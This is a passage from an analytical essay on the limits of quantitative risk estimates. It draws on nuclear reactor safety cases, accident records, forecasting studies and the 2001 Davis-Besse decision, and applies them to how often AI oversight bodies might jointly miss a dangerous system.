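0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

The risk is then about 11 in a million, of which about ten come from the possibility of a flaw. Even if the calculation put the risk at one in a billion, the total would still be about ten in a million.

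Ord and colleagues defend a flaw rate of at least one in 1,000 with evidence from published science. One study they cite estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher. Another study found errors in about 11% of statistical results in papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most were rounding or transcription mistakes.

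Their best example concerns the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States. A key analysis in its safety report took about 30 steps to estimate that the yearly risk of creating a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw in the safety case. It treated Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets had perished. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion, so the flaw that experts had missed had not made the risk look too small.

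One objection is that an unknown error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when the calculated probability is almost zero, nearly all the other possible values are higher. A harder problem is that P(X|not A) is close to a guess, as they admit. In the example, changing it from one in 100 to one in 10,000 cuts the total from 11 in a million to 1.1 in a million. The formula makes this dependence clear but provides no way to estimate P(X|not A). Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, also want analysts to treat doubt about a claim formally, and expect expert judgment to remain part of the process.

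Adding independent arguments reduces the chance that all of them are wrong. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for doing this. The study argued that any microscopic black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. If they were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. This approach applies defense in depth to reasoning and has the same weakness, because one mistaken assumption could undermine several arguments.

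The formula changes very small estimates most and would barely change a calculated risk of 10%. But for oversight bodies, the chance of a flawed argument may be far above one in 1,000, because analysts often assume independence with little evidence. Suppose an analyst assumes independence and calculates a joint miss probability of 0.1%, but there is a 20% chance that the bodies share so many weaknesses that β is 0.5 and they jointly miss 5%. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 1.1%, which is about 11 times the original estimate.

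### Why reactor estimates lack the usual check

Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, argue that this weakness affects reactors more than almost any other technology. People trust engineers largely because they can see that their products work, and engineers can usually measure a product's reliability by counting how often it fails in use. But a regulator has to judge a reactor before it runs, and there are too few reactors, of too many designs, to provide the millions of years of experience that the claims would require.

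Analysts estimate a reactor's reliability from tests of components and models of how the components interact. Those tests and models have to be closer to perfect when the reactor is supposed to be more reliable. Errors too small to matter for a bridge can dominate an estimate of reliability over millions of years, and they may stay hidden until an accident. Downer and Ramana conclude that estimates of reactor reliability don't deserve the authority that engineering has earned elsewhere. They add that it would make no sense to be 99.9999999% certain that a reactor won't fail but only 80% certain of that figure, because the figure should already account for the doubt. Ord and colleagues' formula is a way to include that doubt in the estimate.

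Their main case is the AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor whose design the NRC approved in 2005. Westinghouse calculated that the reactor's core would melt once in 2.4 million years of operation, and that a large release of radioactivity would happen once in 27 million. Much of the claimed safety came from a new emergency cooling system that needs no outside power. A tank in the roof, which holds enough water for about three days, pours water onto the steel vessel around the reactor, and air flowing through openings in the outer concrete building carries away the heat.

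Arnold Gundersen, a former nuclear industry executive, argued that the openings would expose the steel to corrosion and let radioactivity escape if the steel leaked. Westinghouse replied that regular inspections would find corrosion in time, and the NRC agreed. Gundersen pointed to plants where inspections had not found it in time. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, corrosion had gone through a containment vessel's metal surface before anyone discovered it in 2009.

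John Ma, a structural engineer at the NRC, filed a formal dissent about the outer building. About 60% of its walls would be made of a prefabricated module that had failed a brittleness test. Westinghouse could not run another required test at its facilities and used computer models instead. The NRC answered that the failed test was not meant for such a new kind of structure, that the models included conservative margins, and that the engineering code behind the tests was not mandatory. Ma thought a new design called for more caution. He also argued that nobody could tell which margins were conservative without the understanding that the missing test should have provided, but the NRC overruled him.

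Downer and Ramana use the disputes to show how much a figure such as one in 2.4 million depends on judgment. They don't claim that the AP1000 is less safe than other reactors. We can't tell from the disputes whether the figure is too high or too low, or by how much. The disputes also aren't evidence for qualitative review, since Ma and the NRC disagreed about whether a building met an engineering code, and the NRC resolved the disagreement without estimating a probability.

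A system can be more reliable than anyone can prove beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini mention US telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990, and the evidence for that came from heavy use. They also note that engineers can build in extra strength against conditions worse than they expect. So Downer and Ramana go too far when they argue that we should expect reactors to be unreliable because engineers who don't understand a reactor well enough to predict its failures don't understand it well enough to prevent them.

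### The case for calculating anyway

George Apostolakis, a risk analyst at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later an NRC commissioner, defended the method in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003). He argues that critics should judge it as a complement to traditional safety methods, because engineers always use its insights together with traditional safety requirements. He also considers peer review an essential part of the method. The paper gives examples of practical benefits from nuclear power, space systems and an incinerator for chemical agents. Like the NRC, Apostolakis favors risk-informed decisions.

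This is a good answer to anyone who would discard the calculation because it can't stand alone, but a weaker one to Downer and Ramana, who are mainly worried about how institutions use the results. They agree that leading risk analysts, including Apostolakis, acknowledge the method's subjectivity and prefer to use it for comparing designs. But they say that the NRC presents its assessments to the public as objective and definitive. They quote 2004 NRC guidelines that told staff to avoid phrases such as "I cannot guarantee" when discussing reactor safety, so the restrictions of 1979 had not settled how officials should talk about the numbers.

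Bayesians reply that a probability expresses how strongly someone should believe something given the available evidence, so an estimate can be useful even without a long record of failures. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when decision-makers can't avoid a choice, because doing nothing is also an option they would be choosing, they have to work with rough probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative judgments.

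Approving the release of an AI system implies a judgment about how likely it is to be dangerous, even if no one states a probability. Suppose that delaying a system would cost $1 billion and that releasing a dangerous one would cost $1 trillion. If a government weighs only expected costs, it should release the system only when the chance of a missed danger is below one in 1,000. An official who approves the release without giving a probability has still acted as if the chance were below one in 1,000. Critics can question that implied claim, but the decision doesn't show that the official knows the probability, or whether it is one in 2,000 or one in two million.

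Bayesian methods can also make better use of a clean record when other evidence exists. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) consider a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the risk at 1.8%. But the standard agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, which it would be odd to ignore. When Winkler and colleagues included that evidence in a plausible prior, which describes what someone believed before seeing the new data, the upper bound fell to 0.11%.

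The improvement depends on that earlier experience. Without it, analysts often choose a prior meant to express ignorance, and Winkler and colleagues show that the usual versions give very different results when no failures have occurred. After ten trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability ranges from almost zero to about 24%, depending on which version the analyst picks.

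They also show that a deliberately high estimate can make people less cautious. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The 3/n rule gave a high estimate of the test's false-positive rate, which implied only a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. An estimate that used all the available information put the chance at 5.3%. Similarly, an official who uses a deliberately high estimate of an AI evaluator's false-alarm rate could dismiss a real warning.

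### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

Nuclear reactors have now run long enough to test some of the predictions. The usual prediction is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of fuel-damaging accidents per reactor per year. It can be compared with the observed rate, which is the number of such accidents divided by the total years of operation across all reactors (reactor-years).

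Nuclear accidents are hard to count, and their rates are hard to estimate. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) reports that there is no authoritative, comprehensive public record of them and that "nuclear accident" is loosely defined. Rose and Sweeting (2016) relied on lists from the *Guardian* newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool because the International Atomic Energy Agency did not publish a list. They counted only core melts and estimated one per 3,704 reactor-years.

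An analyst must also decide whether the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors melted down after the same tsunami, was one accident or three. With Three Mile Island and the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, the total is either three or five. The world's reactors had accumulated roughly 15,000 reactor-years by 2011, so the rate is one accident per 5,000 or per 3,000 reactor-years. Counting Fukushima as one accident is better for testing a prediction, because its meltdowns had a common cause and were not independent.

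The following figures show the number of accidents expected in 15,000 reactor-years at different core-melt rates, and the probability of three or more if accidents are independent. The industry's estimates are those implied by the Electric Power Research Institute's reply to the Lewis group.

| Assumed core-melt rate | Expected accidents | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 (industry's worst case) | 3 | 58% |
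| 1 in 20,000 (Reactor Safety Study) | 0.75 | 4% |
| 1 in 240,000 (industry's most likely value) | 0.06 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015 | 0.00006% |

The Reactor Safety Study's figure looks too low by a factor of about four, but with so few accidents this could partly be bad luck. The accident record is strong evidence against the industry's claim that the study was probably too pessimistic, and even stronger evidence against a rate of one in a million for the world's reactors as a whole.

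More elaborate analyses support the same view. Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, used Bayesian methods and found that the record rules out the industry's analyses at a very high confidence level. He adds that the industry's position on nuclear liability suggests that the industry has reached the same conclusion. Downer and Ramana state that catastrophic accidents have been orders of magnitude more frequent than official assessments predicted. The work they cite includes Thomas Cochran's testimony to Congress a month after Fukushima.

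Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, studied 216 accidents and lesser incidents. They measured severity in dollars, so they could use many more events than the few core melts. The abstract, which the Rising Powers Initiative reproduces, gives a 50% chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years with 388 reactors in operation. If the rate is constant, that means an average of one such event per 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years, approximately. This rate differs from a core damage frequency because a core can melt without causing costs on that scale. Three Mile Island, for example, released far less radioactivity than Fukushima.

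Defenders of the predictions can reply that the accidents happened at unusual plants. Downer and Ramana report that governments have treated both Chernobyl and Fukushima as exceptions that reveal little about other reactors. The argument is reasonable for Chernobyl, whose Soviet design differed greatly from the American reactors in the Reactor Safety Study. If Chernobyl is excluded, two accidents remain. The study's rate gives a 17% chance of at least that many, so the record no longer counts much against it. The industry's most likely value still gives only about a 0.2% chance. Fukushima is harder to exclude, because the Vermont Yankee plant in the United States had a similar reactor design. Every accident also has some unusual feature, so an analyst who excludes accidents for that reason will never find a prediction wrong.

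The evidence is mixed on another reply, that reactors have become safer. The University of Sussex reported in a news release about the Wheatley study that accidents had become substantially less frequent but that disasters on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima remained a serious risk. Sovacool notes in *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* that the accident rate fell from the 1960s until Chernobyl, and that the high early rate has little influence on the cumulative estimate because few reactors were operating then. Rose and Sweeting found that learning from past accidents had little or no effect, depending on which list of accidents they used. Raju reports that his conclusion holds under any reasonable allowance for differences in safety standards over time and between regions.

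Rose and Sweeting expected that more than one core melt could occur somewhere in the world within a decade. A decade without one would be only weak evidence that they were wrong, because at their estimated rate, 400 reactors would still have about a one in three chance of running for ten years without a core melt.

Calculated accident rates can be too low because analysts assume better conditions than plants actually have. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2000) compared the assumptions in US risk assessments with operating records. The assessments assumed that plants always complied with safety requirements and had no design problems, but plants reported more than a thousand violations and hundreds of design problems each year. These discrepancies support the view that errors in the calculated rates often make plants look safer than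 they are, although they don't give a corrected rate.

The historical record doesn't directly test a new design such as the AP1000, which could be much safer than the average older reactor. Showing that it is 100 times safer than the historical average would take over a million reactor-years without a core melt. The record gives a strong reason to doubt such claims in general, but it can't establish the failure probability of a particular reactor.

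### Applying the limits to oversight bodies

Oversight bodies are easier to test than reactors in that the failure rates worth measuring are much higher. A reactor designer may need to know whether accidents happen once in a million years, whereas a government would learn something useful if it found that an evaluator misses 10% of dangers instead of 1%. If the evaluator caught every one of about 300 planted dangers, that would support an upper bound of 1% on its miss rate. Running that many tests would be a lot of work, but possible.

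However, the cases have to be comparable. Littlewood and Strigini stress that tests predict later reliability only if they represent the conditions of use, and that a repair can introduce new faults. An evaluator may replace its staff, adopt new tests or lose access to a developer's systems, while the AI models it examines also change. If it sees 30 planted cases a year and changes its methods every year, its record under any one set of methods cannot support a bound below about 10%. Combining the years would give a lower figure only if its performance had stayed much the same, which is what the government is trying to find out. The government also lacks a good prior, because it has no equivalent of the old contrast agent, whose failure rate was known from thousands of similar cases.

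Unlike pumps, people also respond to being measured. An evaluator that suspects a case is planted may examine it more carefully than usual, and a developer that learns how the tests work may prepare its models for them. Both would make the evaluator look more reliable than it is on real cases. A change in funding or political leadership could later alter the evaluator's performance without changing anything the tests measured.

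Near misses provide evidence sooner than complete failures. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, argues that analysts should use precursors and near misses, and assess dependencies among events as well as the probability of each. With three oversight bodies, a near miss would be a case that two miss and the third catches. If each body independently misses 10% of cases, this should happen in about 2.7% of cases, while all three should miss 0.1%. A much higher near-miss rate would be an early sign that the bodies share weaknesses, or at least find the same cases hard.

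Disproving an overconfident claim also takes far fewer cases than proving a correct one. If a developer says that the three bodies jointly miss only 0.1% of dangers, a government would need about 3,000 cases to confirm it. But two joint misses in the first 100 representative cases would be enough to reject it, since that would happen only about 0.5% of the time if the claim were true.

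## Controlled studies of analysts, forecasters and decision-makers

We can test estimates against the accident record, but we can't use it to tell whether people judge risks better with numbers than with words. Researchers have studied that more directly by giving several teams the same system to analyze, scoring hundreds of thousands of forecasts, and showing decision-makers the same risk in different forms. The results bear on different parts of the charge that numerical estimates are falsely precise. Some critics say that analysts can't make distinctions as fine as the numbers they write down. Others worry that numbers make analysts or their readers overconfident.

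### Separate teams, one system

If a calculated probability reflects the system and not the analyst, separate teams analyzing the same system should get similar answers. In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, organized exercises to test this. Poucet (1991), in *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*, lists four exercises, which covered systems reliability, common-cause failure, human reliability and the modeling of accident sequences.

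The common-cause exercise is the closest to the problem of the three oversight bodies. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes how ten teams worked on the same problems about a real system, the auxiliary feedwater supply of the Grohnde reactor in West Germany. They had to identify which failures could depend on each other, model them and quantify them. Teams can disagree at any of those stages, and two that include different shared causes will get different answers even if they use the same failure rates. The organizers hoped that the exercises would eventually lead to consensus procedures, which suggests that analysts did not yet have them.

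Human behavior is harder to model than equipment such as pumps. *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) covers the exercise on human error, in which fifteen teams from eleven countries took part.

Even if all the teams agreed, they could all be wrong. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with essay grading. Some graders go by their overall impression, while others add up points for separate qualities, so two graders who think equally well of an essay may still give it different grades. Even matching grades don't prove that the grade reflects what the student knows. Checking that takes an outside measure, such as an exam on the same subject. Two engineers could likewise turn the same opinion into different numbers, agreeing that three oversight bodies share most of their tests but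 setting β at 0.1 and 0.5.

The International HRA Empirical Study compared analysts' predictions of how reactor crews would perform in simulated accidents with the crews' actual performance at the Halden laboratory in Norway. The analysts used human reliability analysis (HRA), the part of PRA that deals with people's mistakes. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* stresses that earlier exercises had mainly compared methods with each other. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports comparisons for nine actions that crews had to take after a steam generator tube broke, and four after the reactor lost its feedwater. A later US study made the same kind of comparison, and *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* presents the data from both.

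The predictions were often far off. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports a spread of "close to three digits" between calculated and experimental results, which appears to mean a factor of nearly 1,000. By comparison, moving β from 0 to 0.5 in the three-body example changes the joint miss probability only fiftyfold. The paper describes an underestimate in one accident scenario and an overestimate in another case, so no single correction would have fixed the predictions. It attributes the errors to unclear guidance, which made the depth of the analysis depend on each analyst's knowledge.

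However, the simulator trials couldn't test very small probabilities, because only 14 crews took part. Even if all 14 carried out an action correctly, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 19%. The trials could still show that an analyst had rated a hard action as easy.

We also can't infer from a thousandfold spread whether the analysts disagreed about which actions were riskiest. If one analyst's estimate for every action were 1,000 times another's, both would still rank the actions in the same order. A much larger study of a different profession provides better evidence on ranking.

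### Overconfidence in numbers and in words

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials made over 60,000 estimates of the chance that a statement was true. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

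Statements the officials rated as more likely were true more often, but their estimates were far from the actual frequencies. Statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time, those they rated 80% likely were true 55% of the time, and those they rated 95% likely were true 62% of the time.

Researchers usually measure such errors with the Brier score, the squared difference between the estimate and the truth, with true counted as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. An estimate of 60% scores 0.16 if the statement is true and 0.36 if it is false, and someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25, because their overconfidence canceled out the benefit of their considerable knowledge.

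This partly supports the use of relative estimates. An official who rates one danger at 95% and another at 80% is probably right about which is likelier, but the real gap in this sample was 7 percentage points, not 15. Exaggerating the gap doesn't change a ranking of weaknesses, but it may distort a calculation that weighs the gap between two options against the difference in their cost.

The wording of a question also changed the answers. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and asked others the reverse. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100%, but across 280 questions they came to 110%. If experts on AI oversight have the same bias, a government that asks how likely an evaluator is to catch a danger will get a more comforting answer than one that asks how likely the evaluator is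 to miss it. Asking half of the experts one version and half the other would show how large the bias is.

Officials were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Friedman had some officials choose from terms such as "likely" and "almost certain", and the statements they called almost certain were false 32% of the time. A reviewer who is almost certain that three oversight bodies are independent deserves as much suspicion as one who puts the probability at 95%.

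An earlier experiment suggests that numbers can make overconfidence somewhat worse. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, put 35 questions to 208 officials and 1,561 people recruited online. They randomly assigned each person to answer either in percentages or by choosing from seven verbal terms. To compare the groups, they converted the terms to typical numerical values and rounded the percentages to the same values. Brier scores were 14% worse for officials who used percentages than for those who used words, and the gap in the online group was 11%. With a different conversion, based on how people usually read the terms, the gaps shrank to 6% and 4%.

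The people using percentages chose extreme values more often, which explained the gap. One possible reason is that someone who wants to signal a little doubt will write 90% or 95%, whereas "very likely" also covers lower probabilities. The weakest estimators accounted for most of the gap. Among people who scored better than the median, scores were about the same with percentages as with words.

This overconfidence is at least partly correctable. In the 2025 study, Friedman gave some officials a short text explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident. They spent an average of two minutes on it, and their mean Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not seen it. That is a good improvement for so little reading, but 0.274 is still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

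These surveys measured quick intuitions, which an institution's procedures might correct. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence officials, which were underconfident, and suggests that an organization's procedures can check its members' overconfidence or even overcorrect it. The reactor estimates took years of work, so the error rates from the surveys don't directly apply to them.

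### What rounding costs a forecaster

An overconfident numerical estimate can still contain detail that a word such as "likely" would lose. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) looked for such detail in 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The 1,832 forecasters answered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

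Every forecaster gave percentages. The researchers then replaced each percentage with the midpoint of a broader category and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. With three categories, for instance, they replaced every forecast between 67% and 100% with 83.3%. The categories imitate official language. The seven-category version corresponds to a scale of terms from "remote" to "almost certain", the three-category version to low, moderate and high confidence, and the two-category version to phrases such as "we judge", which mean only that something is probably true.

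| Forecasters | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters (top 2% each year) | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
| All forecasters | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

The figures are median increases in the Brier score. The superforecasters' are so large partly because their scores were very low to begin with.

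These results contradict the claim that numbers add no information in such an uncertain field. They also show that an ordinary forecaster loses very little accuracy when estimates are rounded to a scale of seven defined terms, and that the losses become serious with only two or three categories. A reviewer who can only declare oversight bodies "sufficiently independent" or not is using two categories. The rounding may even understate the accuracy lost by using words, because it assumes that readers take each term to mean the middle of its range.

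Forecasters didn't need special talent to make fine distinctions. Working in a group and an hour of training both helped. People who answered more questions also did better, though perhaps partly because a longer record makes small losses easier to detect. Education, numeracy and style of thinking made little difference once the researchers controlled for forecasting skill.

Fine distinctions were least reliable among extreme probabilities, the range that includes estimates of rare failures. Across all forecasters, rounding every estimate from 0% to 14% to the midpoint, about 7%, improved the median Brier score by 0.5% but worsened the mean by 3.4%. On a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the median improved by 7.5%. Many people who wrote 1% or 2% would apparently have scored no worse with 7%. The superforecasters' small probabilities did contain information,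 since rounding them made the group's median Brier score 32% worse.

An error that hardly matters in a forecasting tournament can become very large in a risk assessment, because risk assessments multiply probabilities. If three independent oversight bodies each miss 1% of dangers, all three will miss one danger in a million, but that rises to 343 in a million if each misses 7%.

The Brier score is also a weak test of estimates for rare events. If the true probability is q and a forecaster says p, the error adds (p−q)² to the expected score. Saying 1% when the truth is 0.1% adds about 0.00008, while saying 60% when the truth is 70% adds 0.01, over a hundred times as much. A forecaster can therefore win tournaments and still be wrong by a factor of ten about rare failures.

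The tournament questions were also precise enough for judges to record the outcomes, and forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed. By contrast, if three oversight bodies all miss the same dangerous system, people may never find out, or may find out only ten years later, when the bodies have changed. The case for numbers is much stronger for narrower questions, such as whether an evaluator will catch a dangerous system that a government plants next month, because officials could answer dozens of those a year, see the results and improve.

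Differences between the studies may explain why percentages did well here and badly in the 2017 experiment. Everyone in the tournament gave percentages, so the researchers could measure only what is lost by rounding them, not how the same people would have done had they thought in words from the start. The tournament forecasters had also practiced, since the study counted only people who made at least 25 predictions in a year.

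### How readers take words and numbers

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed among themselves that the plan had about a 30% chance of success, but they wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Friedman and colleagues recount that Kennedy thought this meant the odds were favorable, while the general who wrote the report had expected readers to understand "not too good".

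*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reviews research that found people vary considerably in how they interpret such phrases. A defined scale helps only if readers adopt its definitions. The following table compares a seven-part scale that US intelligence agencies have used with typical readings of the same terms, which Friedman and colleagues took from a review of earlier studies.

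| Term | Official range | Typical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 15–28% | 8% |
| Unlikely | 29–42% | 16% |
| Even chance | 43–56% | 50% |
| Likely | 57–71% | 69% |
| Very likely | 72–85% | 85% |
| Almost certain | 86–100% | 86% |

The mismatch between the official scale and readers' interpretations is worst for low probabilities, so it would tend to make oversight look better than the reviewer meant. If a reviewer who follows the official scale calls each of three independent bodies "unlikely" to miss a danger, meaning about 35%, the probability that all three miss it is about 4.3%. A reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 16% would calculate 0.4%.

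Numbers avoid this confusion, but they might also impress readers too much. In the 2017 research, Friedman and colleagues tested this by describing hypothetical hostage rescues, drone strikes and aid to local forces, giving the chances either in words or in percentages. If numbers create an illusion of rigor, people who see them should be more willing to act and less interested in waiting for more information.

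Support for acting was lower with percentages than with words in two groups, and showed no clear difference in a third. Among 1,458 people recruited online, it was 0.45 points lower on a seven-point scale with percentages. Among 199 officials who judged only a hostage rescue, it was 4.52 with percentages and 5.33 with words, and support for waiting was about a point higher with percentages. In the main group of 208 officials, overall support for acting was 0.10 points lower with percentages, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

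The choice of percentages may explain some of this caution. In the version of the hostage rescue that the 199 officials read, the researchers translated "unlikely" as 35% for the risk of harming civilians, more than twice the typical reading. They used 65% for "likely", the chance that the hostages were there, and 80% for "very likely", the chance of getting them out alive. The last two figures together give a 52% chance of success, compared with 59% under typical readings. The people who saw percentages may have been judging a riskier mission, although those who saw words also had the seven terms laid out in order. The experiment is good evidence that numbers don't make readers more willing to act, but weaker evidence that numbers in themselves make people careful.

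The study also did not test political misuse. Unlike an official who already wants to approve an AI system, the participants had no stake in the imaginary missions and could not choose which estimate to look at.

### Stated uncertainty and trust

The executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study gave one of its most reassuring figures without an uncertainty range. Officials who leave out uncertainty often fear that admitting it would reduce public trust in them. Van der Bles and colleagues tested whether it does in five experiments with 5,780 people.

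In one experiment, 1,122 people read about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others also saw a written statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the statement. Only the drop with the statement was statistically significant. Trust in the report's writers was almost the same with the range as with the figure alone.

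The pattern held for migration, a more divisive subject, and people's prior attitudes to immigration did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty. A similar test involved 1,531 readers of an article on UK unemployment on the BBC News website. Adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% around the 3.9% rate made the figure seem less certain but did not reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. When the researchers pooled their other four experiments, ranges slightly reduced trust in numbers, by about a quarter as much as verbal warnings did.

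Fear of losing trust is therefore a poor reason to leave out a range. A wide range should make people rely less on the central figure, but it may not, so publishing one may not answer the charge of false precision. In an experiment on unemployment, van der Bles and colleagues doubled or halved the width of the range, and readers' sense of how uncertain the figure was barely changed. In another, a news article reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, yet readers trusted the figure about as much as when they saw no range. A minister could publish a joint miss probability of "1.1%, range 0.2% to 5%" and find that the public remembers 1.1% and trusts it. Explaining what decision would change at each end of the range might help, but these experiments didn't test that.

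They also concerned official statistics about the present or recent past, in which readers have little at stake. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, agreed that a growing body of research found no harm to credibility, but thought it unclear how far this applied during the COVID-19 pandemic. The public could be similarly anxious when given an estimate of the chance that regulators will miss a dangerous AI system.

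### How far the results reach oversight bodies

None of these studies asked anyone to estimate how often an oversight body would miss a dangerous AI system, or to make a decision based on such an estimate. The simulator trials, where calculated probabilities performed worst, are the closest match because an oversight body also depends on skilled people noticing a problem and responding correctly. Numerical estimates performed best in the tournament, but it is less comparable because its questions were short-range and all had answers.

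This evidence supports the charge of false precision against people who estimate small absolute probabilities without regular feedback, but it contradicts the general claim that numerical judgments contain no more information than words. The experiments on readers give little support to the idea that numbers make people reckless, though they suggest that people overlook how wide a range is. Officials were also badly overconfident when they expressed their judgments in words, so the charge applies to qualitative verdicts too.

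A government could fill part of the gap with an exercise like those at Ispra. It could give several teams the same file on three oversight bodies and ask each to independently rank the bodies' weaknesses and estimate q and β. If the teams agreed on the rankings but not on β, the government would know it could use the rankings but not the estimates of β. It could then plant dangerous cases, as the Halden researchers staged accidents, to test whether the teams that agreed were also right.

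## A regulator's decision made with a number, Davis-Besse 2001

Experiments on how people handle risk figures can't show how an agency uses one when a company is waiting for its decision. In November 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio run for seven weeks past the deadline for a safety inspection, partly because of a numerical risk estimate. After the plant shut down, its owner found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin lining. The NRC had missed this danger, and others then audited its reasoning in detail. The fullest account is *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigated federal agencies for Congress. Three university engineers reviewed the risk calculation for the report.

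### The 1995 policy and the five principles

In 1979 the NRC had barred its staff from basing decisions mainly on the Reactor Safety Study's figures. Its later policy statement, *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), called for much more use of PRA, wherever methods and data were good enough, alongside the agency's deterministic rules. A deterministic rule names a challenge that a plant must withstand, such as a broken pipe, and requires protection against it without calculating how likely it is. The NRC expected PRA to widen the list of challenges and show which mattered most, but did not intend it to replace defense in depth. It also pointed out that PRA often exposes uncertainty but does not create it, because the uncertainty comes from limits to knowledge.

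The NRC received 17 letters about a draft of the policy. One commenter complained that the draft gave no consistent criteria for accepting PRA results in licensing decisions, and the agency promised to develop them. Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC first issued in 1998, supplied criteria for requests to change the terms of a plant's license. A change should comply with the regulations, preserve enough defense in depth, keep sufficient safety margins, add little to the risk of core damage, and be monitored afterward. The decision is risk-informed because the calculated risk is one of five tests.

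The guide sets numerical limits for that test. The NRC generally refuses a change that would raise the core damage frequency by 10⁻⁵ per year (one in 100,000) or more. It considers increases between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ but wants further analysis, and it generally approves smaller ones. The other four principles have no numerical limits. GAO found that the guide did not explain how to show that a plant met them, whether any took precedence, or what to do if a plant failed one.

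The NRC (1999) also acknowledged in a February 1999 vote record that PRA's main weakness is incompleteness, meaning that analysts can't identify every threat or adequately model all the threats they do identify.

### The shutdown order

The Davis-Besse reactor sits in a steel vessel whose lid, called the vessel head, is six inches thick. Dozens of tubes called nozzles pass through the head and hold the machinery that moves the control rods. The cooling water inside contains boric acid. In 2001 the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks in its nozzles. If a crack ran most of the way around a nozzle, the pressure could blow the nozzle out, and cooling water would escape through the hole. In August the NRC asked the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until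 the end of March 2002, when it planned to shut down for refueling anyway.

The evidence that Davis-Besse had a problem was strong but indirect. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager acknowledged that a leak was probable. The plant's license allowed no such leakage, but the NRC decided that it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown on that basis. It could get that proof only by inspecting the nozzles, which required a shutdown. Its staff instead drafted an order on the ground that the plant might be in a hazardous condition. They had no guidance for such an order, so they borrowed the five principles.

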